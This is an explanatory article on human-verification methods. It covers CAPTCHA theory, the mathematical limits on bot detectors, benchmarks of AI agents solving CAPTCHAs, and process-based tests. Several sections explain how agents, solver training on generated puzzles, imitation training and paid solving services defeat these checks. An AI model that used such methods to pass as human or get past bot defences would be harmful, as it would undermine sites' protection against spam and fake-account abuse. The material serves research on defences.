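# Telling humans from machines by methods that do not weaken as AI improves

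## What a human test measures and how AI progress can weaken it

A human test is a procedure an online service uses to try to tell whether a visitor is a person or a program. The practice dates from 1997, when the search engine AltaVista began asking visitors to type blurred and squiggly letters, according to Communications of the ACM's *Verification Systems Face an Identity Crisis*. Such puzzles, later known as CAPTCHAs, rest on the assumption that software cannot do something people find easy. Services now protect email accounts, surveys, ticket sales, bank logins and votes with many other methods too, from timing a visitor's keystrokes to scanning an iris.

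For example, a discussion site might ask applicants for a username, an email address and a line about why they want to join. The site must decide whether to open an account based only on these answers, the rhythm of the typing and whatever the browser reports about itself. An AI model can produce all of these.

False accounts do harm mainly in large numbers. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, defends sites' wish to block bots because bots make possible abuse that people could not feasibly carry out by hand, such as comment spam or trying stolen passwords on many accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many people. Such attacks are most harmful on sites that rely on counting people. Digg, a site where users vote and comment on links, relaunched with an open beta and shut down again a few months later. Spammers had found it within hours.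 The company banned thousands of accounts and tried both its own tools and outside ones, but its chief executive conceded that nobody could trust the votes and comments any longer, as Engadget's *Digg shuts down for a 'hard reset'* reported.

### Four facts that a test can establish

A test of whether "a human" sent a form may check any of several things. An ability test checks whether the applicant can do something that programs cannot, such as reading a distorted word. A process test checks whether the applicant goes about a task the way people do, hesitating and making typical slips, regardless of whether the answer is right. Other tests check whether the form came from a genuine device, such as a phone whose chip signs a statement about its own origin (an attestation), or whether there is a real person behind the account. That person may also hold many other accounts.

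One of these facts can easily be true while another is false. A shopper who sends an AI agent, a model that operates a browser by itself, to fill in the form is a real person, but the form-filling looks nothing like a person's. A rack of genuine phones controlled by one script passes every device check with nobody in the room. Someone who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph uses the keyboard like a human, but the text reads like a machine's.

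The shopper's case is now ordinary. Worley (2026), in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working*, points out that Google has added an agent to Chrome that handles tasks on web pages and released it to US users with a paid Google subscription, so a shop that blocks every program now turns away customers. Worley is an executive at a fraud-prevention company and has a product to sell, but the observation does not depend on that. Meanwhile, many sites do a poor job even of telling programs from humans. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test*, reported vendor data that also showed AI agents reaching login, account and payment pages.

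Reddit, a far larger discussion site than Digg, had to choose among these facts in March 2026, the month Digg closed. Accounts whose posting speed or activity pattern looks automated must now confirm that a real person operates them, according to PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human*. The company prefers passkeys, login keys that a device stores and that the user typically unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. In the company's words, a passkey shows only that "a human probably did something". It does not prove that each account belongs to a different person, so one person could confirm many accounts. Reddit also named World ID, which uses biometrics to show that someone is human, and put government identity checks last, as the least private and least secure option. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* adds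 that Reddit does not plan to act against people who post AI-written text. It wants to establish that a person is behind the account, and it leaves the question of who composed the words to voters and moderators.

Even a method aimed at the right fact can establish less than it appears to. Ari Juels, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Communications of the ACM that a fingerprint scan arriving at a server does not guarantee that the scan was legitimate or that anyone supervised it. He also concedes that a credential he helped to design, which is derived from a driver's licence, does not show that its holder rather than an AI is acting. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes phone numbers, email addresses and hardware keys as "not scarce". Requiring them raises the price of a Sybil attack, but because anyone can get more of them, they do not show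 that two accounts belong to two people.

The operators of the site with the sign-up form need to know what abuse they want to prevent. If the concern is spam, making each account somewhat harder or more expensive to create may be enough. If members will vote, the site needs something close to one account per person. No puzzle can ensure that, however hard it is, because a person who solves it once can solve it again to open another account.

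### The gap between two pass rates

Suppose the site puts a puzzle under the form. Let h be the share of people who pass it, and let m(c) be the share of attempts by a machine of capability c that pass. Using a single number for capability is a simplification, because models are better at some tasks than others. The puzzle is useful only to the extent that h exceeds m(c). If 90% of people and 5% of machine attempts pass, the gap h − m(c) is 85 percentage points.

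Human eyesight, memory and patience do not improve from year to year, so h is fixed for any given puzzle, while m(c) rises as models improve. A harder puzzle lowers m(c) for a time, but it also lowers h, and eventually any version hard enough to stop programs will stop people too. The gap can even turn negative. According to Communications of the ACM, complicated checks often obstruct people more than machines, and people with sensory or cognitive impairments fare worst.

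Some gaps between people and software come only from a temporary limit of the software. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to people and to three AI agents. Many of the tasks on which the agents fell behind involved continuous motion, and the agents were working from still screenshots. The researchers expect the difference to shrink once models handle continuous video better. If they are right, a puzzle built on moving figures would protect a site only for a short time.

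A method is capability-independent if it would still separate people from machines even if models could do every mental task a person can. No ability test qualifies, because m(c) would then be at least as high as h on every possible task. A capability-independent method has to check something other than mental performance, such as possession of a particular chip or a past visit to a registration office. Such a method may still be easy to cheat in other ways. For example, a real person can pass a test and hand the result to someone else's program. This is called renting, and its price depends on wages.

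Retries make a narrow pass rate much less reassuring than it looks. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a program passes each attempt with probability p = 0.05, its chance of passing at least once in n = 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. On average it needs twenty attempts per account, so if each attempt costs a fraction of a cent, an account costs less than 20 cents.

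A site can limit attempts, but this has two drawbacks. First, a single attempt would shut out the 10% of people who fail the first time. Three attempts would let 99.9% of people through if their failures are independent (1 − 0.1^3), but a person with poor eyesight may fail all three for the same reason, and the machine's success rate rises to 14%. Second, a limit per visitor works only if the site can tell visitors apart. An attacker who can pose as a thousand visitors gets a thousand times as many attempts, and an ability test cannot prevent such a Sybil attack.

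### What the best possible detector can achieve

Many methods compute a score from typing rhythm, mouse paths or text, and the site treats a visitor as a machine if the score is above a threshold it has chosen. Lowering the threshold catches more machines but also misclassifies more people. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

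Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved an upper limit on the AUC of every possible detector. They were writing about text, but the proof applies to any kind of output. The limit depends only on the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and machine outputs. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of outputs, between the probability that a human's output falls in the set and the probability that a machine's does. It ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap.

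Suppose the site records only whether the form took a short, medium or long time to fill in. The shares are 10%, 50% and 40% for people, and 60%, 30% and 10% for programs. The event with the largest difference is "short", at 60% against 10%, so TV is 0.5.

The result is

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2,

and the argument for it is brief. Fix a threshold. The outputs that the detector then flags form a set, which is to say an event. By the definition of TV, the share of machines flagged can exceed the share of humans flagged by at most TV. The detection rate is therefore no higher than the false-alarm rate plus TV, and of course it cannot exceed 1. Now plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. The curve has to stay below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1, and then runs flat. The AUC is the area under the curve, so it is at most the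 area under that line: the unit square less a triangle in the upper left corner whose two short sides are each 1 − TV. That leaves 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to the formula above.

For TV = 0.5, the triangle has an area of 0.125 and the ceiling is 0.875. For TV = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, not far above guessing. An actual detector may not reach the ceiling; in the form-filling example, the best one reaches about 0.79. But Sadasivan and colleagues showed that for any human distribution, there is some machine distribution and some detector that reaches the ceiling exactly, so no tighter formula holds in general.

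A test with an AUC of 0.9 can still be useless for deciding who gets an account, because a site cares only about the part of the ROC curve where false alarms are rare. Suppose the site will tolerate wrongly flagging 1% of its real applicants as machines. Then it can catch at most 51% of the machines at TV = 0.5, and at most 21% at TV = 0.2. Catching 90% of them at the same false-alarm rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, where the ceiling on the AUC is 0.994.

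One technical objection is that programs draw their random choices from a pseudorandom generator, so their outputs form a narrow set that a human would almost never produce, and TV is close to 1 however good the model is. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that no detector with realistic computing power can exploit this without the generator's starting value, which an evader can randomise. For detectors that can run in practice, the ceiling still applies with a negligible correction.

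### When many samples help

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but dispute the pessimistic conclusion, because the ceiling applies to a single observation. A site that watches an account for months has hundreds of posts, and small differences add up across them. As long as TV for a single sample is above zero, the distance between n human samples and n machine samples approaches 1 as n grows, and so does the best achievable AUC. The number of samples needed grows as 1/TV².

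If people pick the left of two buttons half the time and programs pick it 60% of the time, TV is 0.1. One click provides almost no evidence of who made it, but after a hundred independent clicks, a detector that counts left clicks has an AUC of about 0.92. If better imitation lowers the programs' rate to 55%, TV halves and the detector needs four hundred clicks to reach the same AUC. Accuracy can rise faster with real text. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the AUC of a simple word-counting classifier rose from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two.

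The result needs all the samples to come from one source, either all human or all machine, and in its basic form it needs them to be independent. The researchers extend it to dependent samples, but then it requires more of them. Sadasivan and colleagues object that these conditions often fail, because sentences in one document resemble each other, a teacher cannot ask a student for ten essays in place of one, and a person may edit some of a bot's posts. A sign-up form is close to the worst case, since the site gets one short sample and must decide at once. An attacker can also spread posts over many accounts, so that the site has only a handful from each and cannot tell that they belong together. The reply is therefore right about long-lived accounts but gives little help at sign-up.

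### Three routes by which AI progress does harm

This mathematics does not settle whether TV shrinks as AI improves. Sadasivan and colleagues assume it does and support the assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks on artificial text whose exact distribution they knew, and the larger networks came closer to that distribution. In the second, they compared human web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and TV again fell as size rose. They had collapsed the vocabulary into five groups to make this estimate feasible. But the networks in both experiments were trained only to reproduce the text they learned from, so the larger ones imitated it better. Today's agents are trained further to be helpful and to finish tasks. Getting better at those things need not make a model more like a person, and it can make the model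 easier to spot, for example if it fills in a form flawlessly in two seconds.

Greater general ability and imitation training therefore affect different kinds of test. Greater general ability raises m(c) and defeats ability tests. Imitation training, which teaches a model to reproduce human behaviour, including quirks and errors, lowers TV and could defeat process tests.

The best evidence that results and manner are distinct comes from Rmus and colleagues, who work mostly at a company that develops proof-of-human methods. On 13 of their 30 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's. A classifier that used only the scores on those tasks had a mean AUC of 0.55. One that used data on how the tasks were carried out, such as the order of clicks or the reaction to a loss, reached 0.88. By the ceiling formula, an AUC of 0.88 on a task implies a TV of at least 0.51,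 so people and agents with similar scores still behaved very differently. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would presumably match people's scores on more of the tasks. Scores would then be useless for more tasks, but that would not by itself reduce the difference in manner.

Training models to imitate people can weaken this kind of test. Centaur, a model trained on more than ten million human decisions from psychology experiments, passed as human to a classifier in 44% of sessions on three of the tasks, compared with 20% or less for the ordinary agents. When the researchers trained models directly on the behavioural measures that the classifier used, the average pass rate rose to 66%. It fell to 20% on a task the models had not been trained on, which suggests that models have to be trained to imitate people on each task separately.

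How long it stays that way is uncertain. The two routes may merge, because behaving like a person on demand is arguably another mental task. A sufficiently able model could collect human data, work out which measures a test relies on and run the imitation training itself, or write a small program that adds plausible hesitations to its clicks. A process test can therefore last much longer than an ability test without being strictly independent of capability.

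The remaining methods check a device or a credential instead of the visitor's performance. They depend on cryptography, on hardware that keeps its keys secret, and on an enrolment step that establishes that the applicant is real. While these hold, the total variation distance is close to 1 however similar human and machine minds become, because holders of the key can almost always produce a valid signature and others almost never can. AI can weaken these methods by helping an attacker find a flaw in an algorithm, extract a key from a chip or deceive the enroller. In August 2024, Adler and colleagues argued for personhood credentials, digital proofs that the holder is a real person, on the grounds that AI systems cannot pass as a person offline or break state-of-the-art cryptography. The claim about cryptography rests on the absence of any known efficient method for problems such as factoring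 very large numbers, and people or AI could find one. The claim about passing offline protects only enrolment that takes place offline. Many remote checks ask for a selfie of the person holding a driver's licence, and the same researchers warn that AI tools can already produce a realistic one.

Credentials also fail differently from ability tests. An ability test weakens over several generations of models, and its operator can see the pass rate rise. A broken algorithm or a leaked manufacturer's key can invalidate every dependent credential in a day. The operator can replace the algorithm or recall the chip, at some expense, but cannot improve human abilities to keep an ability test working.

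## CAPTCHA puzzles: testing for something machines cannot do

The classic ability test is the CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". AltaVista used distorted letters in 1997. The theory came in 2003, when *CAPTCHA*, by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, defined such a test as a program that generates and grades puzzles that most people can pass but current computer programs cannot.

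The word "current" limits the claim to today's programs. Nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is, mechanically speaking, a program that passes it. Von Ahn and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. A cryptographer assumes that some problem, such as factoring a very large number, is beyond any attacker, and then shows that breaking the code would mean solving that problem. The researchers used an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence instead of factoring.

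### The 2003 definition and its built-in expiry

In their definition, an AI problem consists of a set of instances, a probability distribution over them and a function that gives the right answers. For distorted text, the instances are warped pictures of words and the answers are the words. The problem counts as hard if no current program correctly answers a required share δ of instances within a time limit τ, and the AI community agrees that such a program would be difficult to find.

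A test is an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability above β, and any program that passes it with probability above η can be converted into a solution of the hard problem. With α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and η = 0.1, for instance, at least nine in ten people would pass more than 80% of the time, and a program that passed more than 10% of the time would be a breakthrough in reading distorted text.

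Two further requirements matter for what happened later. The test's code must be public, so that security does not depend on a secret stock of questions. An attacker who obtained those questions would pass without having advanced AI. Software must also be able to generate new instances together with their answers.

Von Ahn and colleagues called the result a win-win because either the puzzle holds and sites can tell people from programs, or someone breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. They hoped that stating the problems precisely would draw security researchers, and even spammers, into AI research, and they pointed to chess as a precisely stated problem that had eventually been overcome. They also acknowledged that many people in the field expected every hard AI problem to be solved eventually. A CAPTCHA is therefore temporary by design, and faster progress in AI shortens its useful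 life.

They thought this tolerable because a CAPTCHA has to hold only until the question is answered, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades. A program written next year cannot pass this year's sign-up tests. When programs learn to solve one problem, the designers can switch to another. If the gap between human and machine success rates has narrowed but not closed, they can set several puzzles in a row. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two puzzles cuts that to 1%. In principle, repetition can widen any gap to nearly 1, although the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the original gap.

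### What fell, and to what

Distorted text was the first kind of CAPTCHA to fail. AltaVista designed its version only to defeat off-the-shelf character recognition, and neural networks later read text puzzles with success rates above 94%, according to the review of earlier attacks in *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026). *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) had 1,400 participants solve 14,000 puzzles and compared their results with published attacks. People took 9 to 15 seconds to solve distorted text and got 50% to 84% right, while bots took less than a second and got 99.8% right, so these puzzles rejected people more often than bots.

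Image grids, which ask the visitor to click every square containing a bus or a traffic light, lasted longer. Salman and Bicakci (2026) report in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* that an attack in 2016 solved about 71% of the image challenges in Google's version, reCAPTCHA v2, and one in 2020 solved about 83%. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer trained an image classifier on 14,000 pictures and came close to a perfect score. However, their classifier could recognize only 13 kinds of object and scored zero on any other, so Google could have defeated it for a while by asking about other objects, such as boats.

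General-purpose models removed that protection. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-Hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented Halligan, a solver that uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that processes both images and text, and treats each puzzle as a search through possible actions. Without training on any particular puzzle, Halligan solved 60.7% of challenges across 26 families, for $2.40 per hundred solutions. It was slow, taking a median of 22 seconds, and visual clutter cut its success rate by 15 to 50 percentage points.

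Puzzles that require reasoning about a scene, such as clicking the small object behind the cube, became solvable by machines in the same period. *Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) broke them into steps that a language model could handle and solved an average of 63.5%, taking more than 100 seconds each. *VIPER Strike* (Qi, He and colleagues, 2026) combined a structured analysis of the picture with a language model's inferences.

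Results from a research group at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, show how quickly AI agents have improved at CAPTCHAs. In 2025, the best agent solved 40% of the puzzles in the group's Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of 20 puzzle types, while people solved 93.3%, according to the university's article *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, reports that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then the leading models of OpenAI and Google, solved simple puzzles of this kind, such as picking out an animal, every time. On "Bingo", where the visitor must swap two cells to complete a row, models passed 80% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute these results to the way the puzzles break down into small steps that an agent can check one by one. In Bingo, the agent reads the grid, lists the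 possible swaps and clicks two cells.

One recent study is more encouraging for puzzle designers. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten common puzzle types, and the best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a pass rate of 90.0%. On five of those types, its pass rate fell from about 98% to 62% when the researchers made the puzzles harder by requiring tighter alignment and adding more confusing candidates. It was lower still, at 23.8%, on the eight types where a right answer counted only if the recorded clicks and drags also looked like a proper solution. That extra condition is a process test, so this last result cannot be credited to the puzzles.

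Scores like these depend heavily on how the experimenters connect the model to the web page. Claude Opus 4.6 passed only 16.0% of a different set of puzzles, in which the model receives a screenshot and must plan all its clicks and drags at once, according to the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) from the Chinese company Ant Group. A model that fails a puzzle in one experiment may pass a similar one in another without having become more capable.

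### Next-Gen CAPTCHAs

Liu and colleagues responded to the collapse by designing 27 new families of puzzle. They started from weaknesses that other researchers had found in AI agents and grouped them into five gaps.

| Gap | What the solver must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scene structure | Work out depth, reflection or shadow from a picture | Find the mirror images that do not match the original |
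| Integration over time | Combine evidence from several moments | Read text that is visible only because it moves against visual noise |
| Counting | Get an exact number right, where one slip changes the answer | Count the holes in a set of shapes |
| Keeping track | Hold an intermediate result in mind | Choose the cube that a flat pattern folds into |
| Turning perception into action | Carry out the right movement in the right place | Drag the pieces of a jigsaw into position |

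Software generates the puzzles and their answers for 25 of the 27 families, and the other two use hand-made examples. The researchers tested each candidate family on people and on Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's faster models. They kept a family only if the model passed fewer than 30% of the pilot puzzles and people passed more than 90%.

The researchers drew a benchmark of 519 puzzles from the surviving families, and the agents did very badly on it. GPT-5.2, set to think as long as it could, scored highest, at 5.9%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 3.2%, Claude Opus 4.5 3.0%, and three others about 1%. More thinking helped little, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.6% at its lowest setting to 3.2% at its highest. Because of the expense, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 and Claude on only 135 of the puzzles, so GPT-5.2's 5.9% means it solved eight.

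People with a background in computer science passed 98.8% of 268 trials and took 31 seconds on average, though they took two minutes on one family of puzzles, which involves matching a wire frame seen from several viewpoints. Eight people without that background, a group closer to a website's real visitors, attempted one puzzle from each family and passed 85.2%. Two of them had only primary schooling, and the oldest, who was in their eighties, passed 66.7%. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but the usual headline comparison, 98.8% against 5.9%, uses the group least likely to have trouble.

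Liu and colleagues also argue that an attack would be prohibitively expensive, but their figures for a cheaper model weaken this claim. The GPT-5.2 run cost $3,122, or about $390 for each puzzle solved. Gemini 3 Flash attempted all 519 puzzles for $6.50, or roughly 40 cents per success. An attacker would use the cheaper model and try again after each failure. Forty cents per success would still be an obstacle for someone who wants a million spam accounts, but not for someone who wants a few hundred votes. The designers would add rate limits, which require a way to recognise returning visitors.

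### Which of the gaps might last

A model can have a low pass rate because it lacks an ability or because the software around it prevents it from using that ability. Ten of the 27 puzzle families test the ability to combine information over time, and GPT-5.2 solved none of the puzzles it attempted in them. But the agent received still screenshots, not video, a temporary limit that Rmus and colleagues also noted in their own agent. In the hidden-text family, the text appears only in the difference between frames, so even a person would fail if given a single frame.

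Some manipulation failures also seem to come from the program running the model. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that examined a jigsaw and pressed "Submit" without dragging a piece. When they ran the same Claude model in three agent programs, its pass rates on the 135-puzzle set were 0%, 1.5% and 4.4%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaptchaArena* that a widely used framework cannot perform certain fine-grained movements, and that every agent running on it had scored zero on six of the 18 puzzle types in another benchmark. They also found a simple failure in Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which averaged 56.6% on four puzzle types that submit automatically and at most 0.5% on the 16 that require pressing a button at the end.

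Sometimes the agent fails because it does not know what the puzzle requires. In the Red Dot family, the visitor must click dots as they appear until a quota is full. Gemini 3 Flash passed 15% of these puzzles. Liu and colleagues then gave it a short hint for each family, written by another model that had read the puzzles' code. With a one-sentence hint, it passed every Red Dot puzzle. The hints barely helped with the other 26 families. The overall pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, and Red Dot accounts for almost all of that rise.

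Later agents have done much better on at least part of the set. In September 2026, Ant Group's UI-Venus-2, trained partly on 70 types of artificially generated CAPTCHA, passed 54.5% of 319 puzzles from 15 of the 27 families. The company chose those families, and perhaps they suited its agent, so the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 5.9%. But even if the agent failed every puzzle in the other 12 families, it would average about 30% across all 27. The best general model without CAPTCHA training passed 20.4% on the same 15 families. UI-Venus-2 also passed 48.6% of Spatial CAPTCHA, a set by Kharlamova, He and colleagues (2026) that asks, for example, what a person standing in a pictured scene can see. Some of those passes will be guesses, because visitors choose from a list of answers.

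*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Meta and several universities, provides the clearest evidence of the remaining gap between people and machines. It contains 125 interactive spatial tasks, such as manoeuvring a sofa around the corner of a corridor, with a new picture after each move. To rule out some other causes of failure, the tasks have no time limit, do not depend on motion between screenshots, and show every clue on the screen. People passed 94.1% of the tasks and took 33 seconds per task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 65.3%, and the best model with downloadable weights, Kimi K3, passed 32.0%.

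The gap now varies widely by task. GPT-6 Astra scored within eight points of people both at imagining an object rotated or folded and at moving and aligning objects. None of the failures that the researchers analysed in the three strongest models came from clicking in the wrong place. The fifth gap that Next-Gen CAPTCHAs relied on, turning perception into action, has therefore nearly closed for the best agents, at least where timing plays no part. Larger gaps remain in judging spatial relations, such as what is behind or inside what (72.0% against 97.3% for people), and in following a scene through a series of frames (52.0% against 94.7%). The agents could step through those frames one at a time, so the lack of video does not fully explain the second gap. Most of the failures came from misreading the picture.

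If any puzzles keep working, they will probably be ones that test that kind of perception, but even those may not work for long. At its maximum thinking setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2% on one version of each task. The human figure comes from three of the researchers, who had not built the tasks but were not typical visitors. If the general public did worse than these three by as much as the second group did in the Next-Gen study, the best model would already be about level with the public.

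Even at the ordinary setting, the 2003 remedy of repeating the test is no longer practical. Suppose a site wants to admit 95% of people but only 5% of machine attempts. If people pass 94.1% of puzzles and machines pass 74.1%, and the results are independent, the site has to set 33 puzzles and allow up to four mistakes. At 33 seconds per puzzle, signing up would take 18 minutes. Against GPT-6 Astra, which scores higher, the site would need around 90 puzzles, which would take 50 minutes.

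### Why every puzzle decays

These numbers will be out of date within months, but they reflect a lasting requirement that nearly every visitor be able to pass a CAPTCHA within seconds and without training. This rules out chess problems, translation and anything else that people learn at different rates. A puzzle can draw only on abilities that a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old share, such as recognising objects, judging space, counting and moving things about.

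That list is short, and AI developers want machines to have everything on it for reasons unrelated to CAPTCHAs. A robot that can find the free space on a table, or an assistant that can operate any web page, needs the same skills. When Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on their spatial puzzles, it also improved at answering questions about videos of real rooms and at showing where a robot should grasp an object. In this case, the 2003 hope that puzzle-solving would advance AI has come true. The overlap also means that progress in robotics or office software will make it easier for machines to solve puzzles that no attacker has yet studied.

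Software must be able to generate and grade the puzzles. This spares the site from writing questions by hand, but a program that produces endless puzzles with correct answers is also an ideal source of training data. Zhang and colleagues built 50,000 puzzles of 20 types and trained Qwen3.5-9B on solved examples of 12,000 of them. Its pass rate rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, compared with 94.1% for people. Part of the gain came from learning to press the submit button. Reinforcement learning, with the grading program supplying the reward, then added another 1.2 percentage points. Ding and colleagues trained the same model on 55,000 generated solutions and raised its pass rate on their harder tasks from 1.6% to 33.1%, enough to overtake models more than 250 times its size.

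A designer can try to avoid this problem by keeping the generator secret, which breaks the 2003 rule, or by making puzzles by hand. Secrecy protects less than it seems to, because the site has to show the puzzles to every visitor and an attacker can collect them. Hand-made puzzles are scarce. The two families in Next-Gen CAPTCHAs that rely on them contributed 11 and 8 puzzles to the benchmark, and a site with thousands of sign-ups a day would soon have to reuse them.

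### Who pays for harder puzzles

Designers can still make puzzles harder, but ordinary users then have more trouble with them. The non-specialist group scored 85.2% on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. At that rate, about 148,000 of a site's million applicants would fail on their first try. Two of the slower families took even the computer scientists more than 70 seconds. The moving puzzles also need up to 9 megabytes of images each, which burdens a slow or metered connection. The researchers suggest serving lighter families to visitors with such connections.

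Some people cannot pass however hard they try. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people may fail a test that depends on telling colours apart, and that a person's native language can also affect success. Their definition includes the share of people who can pass, α, but sets no minimum, so a test that excludes one person in ten (α = 0.9) still satisfies it. The new puzzles also exclude people. A blind visitor cannot count holes in a picture, and someone with a tremor may know where a jigsaw piece belongs but be unable to drop it there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that puzzles can place a greater burden on disabled people and say that real deployments would need alternative formats.

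Alternative formats also help attackers. Many sites offered blind visitors a recording of spoken digits or words instead of the picture, and attackers solved it with ordinary speech recognition, as Ousat and colleagues recount. A program can choose the test that is easiest for a machine, so every format a site adds to accommodate another group of people must also resist machines. Removing the alternatives restores the protection but shuts those people out.

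### Can redesign stay ahead?

Designers can reply that no puzzle needs to last for ever, as long as they produce new ones faster than machines learn to solve the old ones. Liu and colleagues present their system as a pipeline for continually refreshing puzzles, and their benchmark as a sample from it. This argument has some merit. Training on one kind of puzzle does not necessarily carry over to another. In tests by Ding and colleagues, two agents whose makers had trained them on common CAPTCHAs passed at most 3.5% of the new spatial tasks. AI has also made redesign easier. A coding agent wrote the programs behind all 125 TuringSpace tasks, and people only had to check that the results were fair and solvable.

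But "new puzzles" can mean new instances of a known family or new families. A generator easily produces new instances, with different shapes in different places, which stops an attacker from memorising answers but not from training a solver on the family. Only a new family sets a trained solver back, and someone has to find one that people pass easily and machines do not. Liu and colleagues chose families that one model failed in a pilot test, so they selected for that model's weaknesses at the time. There is no particular reason to expect the next model to have the same weaknesses.

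Solvers can adapt quickly, too. Salman and Bicakci paired a fast image classifier with a slower general model that takes over when the classifier is unsure. Each answer from the general model then becomes a training example for the classifier. The system learned to recognise kinds of object that the classifier had never seen, often after one or two puzzles and with no human labelling. The researchers also simulated a year in which the site altered its pictures every month to fool the classifier. The alterations could reduce the classifier's accuracy from 83% to zero, but they did not affect the general model, and the solver recovered in every round. The general model's answers were good enough for training even though only about 70% of them were right. The experiment covered only image grids, and a wholly new type of puzzle would presumably resist solvers for longer.

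The larger difficulty for designers is that general models' first scores on each new family of puzzles keep rising. Every attacker used to start near zero on a new family. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly three quarters of the TuringSpace tasks, and nothing suggests that its developers had prepared it for them. Redesign works well against small, specialised solvers but increasingly badly against a general model that an attacker can rent by the minute. As long as some gap in perception remains between people and models, a steady supply of new families can protect a site whose accounts are worth little to an attacker.

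Attackers can already get past puzzles without waiting for better models, by paying commercial solving services. Ousat and colleagues tried seven of these services, which combine software with paid human workers and charge between $0.10 and $5 per thousand puzzles. The services passed the puzzle-based defences in the study every time. Many site operators already seem to have concluded that puzzles don't keep attackers out. Among 35,786 popular sites whose landing pages carried one of the four big bot defences, 67% used reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no puzzle and instead scores each visitor based on their browser and behaviour. The services' success rate against it averaged 23%.

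## The Process Turing Test: recognising people by how they solve a task

A program that solves every puzzle may still solve them in a way no person would. The cognitive scientists Mayank Agrawal, Mathew Hardy and Milena Rmus want to use that difference to tell people from programs. They work for Roundtable Technologies, which sells a detection service called Proof of Human, and they produced much of the evidence for their approach.

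Roundtable's central claim in *AI Capability isn't Humanness* is that a model can become more capable without becoming more like a person. If that is right, a test of how closely something resembles a person could stay useful as models improve, whereas CAPTCHAs become less useful. Roundtable calls such a test a Process Turing Test. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its answers could pass for a person's. Roundtable's test instead examines how the machine reaches its answers.

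### Why ability and likeness could come apart

Someone writing a short email recalls a few things about the recipient, keeps a handful of ideas in mind and settles for wording that is good enough. A language model may produce the same email, but it works from patterns in billions of texts and can use its whole prompt at once. Roundtable attributes this difference to the different limits on people and models. Slow nerve signals, energy supply and a small working memory restrict how much a person can compute at any moment, whereas a developer can give a model more parameters and hardware. People also keep only a tiny part of what they see and hear, and often have to act before they have finished thinking.

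Such limits led people to rely on shortcuts that leave traces in their behaviour, such as forgetting the middle of a list. There is no particular reason why a model trained to predict text would use the same shortcuts. Scaling loosens a model's limits further but not a person's, so the company expects the gap to widen.

This argument's weak point is that it concerns what happens inside a person or a model, while a website sees only clicks, keystrokes and their timing. Very different mechanisms can produce the same clicks. In *Guilty until proven human*, Agrawal answers that faking a right answer is a routine machine-learning task, but faking a process means reproducing the workings of a brain in real time, which is an unsolved scientific problem. That would be true if the site could inspect the process, but a forger has to match only what the site records.

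Roundtable concedes in *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* that a bot could imitate people on any single task. In the Stroop task, for example, a person names the colour in which a word appears and slows down when the word "BLUE" appears in green, but someone could easily write a "Stroop Bot" with the same bias. Roundtable argues that faking the whole range of human behaviour at once is difficult, and only experiments can show how difficult.

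### Thirty tasks and what agents did differently

The main experiment is by Rmus and colleagues (May 2026). They recruited 100 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies, and kept data from 97. They also collected 50 runs from each of three agents, built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of the 30 tasks had at most ten trials and took under a minute, about as long as a CAPTCHA. Most came from psychology laboratories, where decades of research had established which details of behaviour to measure. The researchers reduced every run to several process features and one score for the result.

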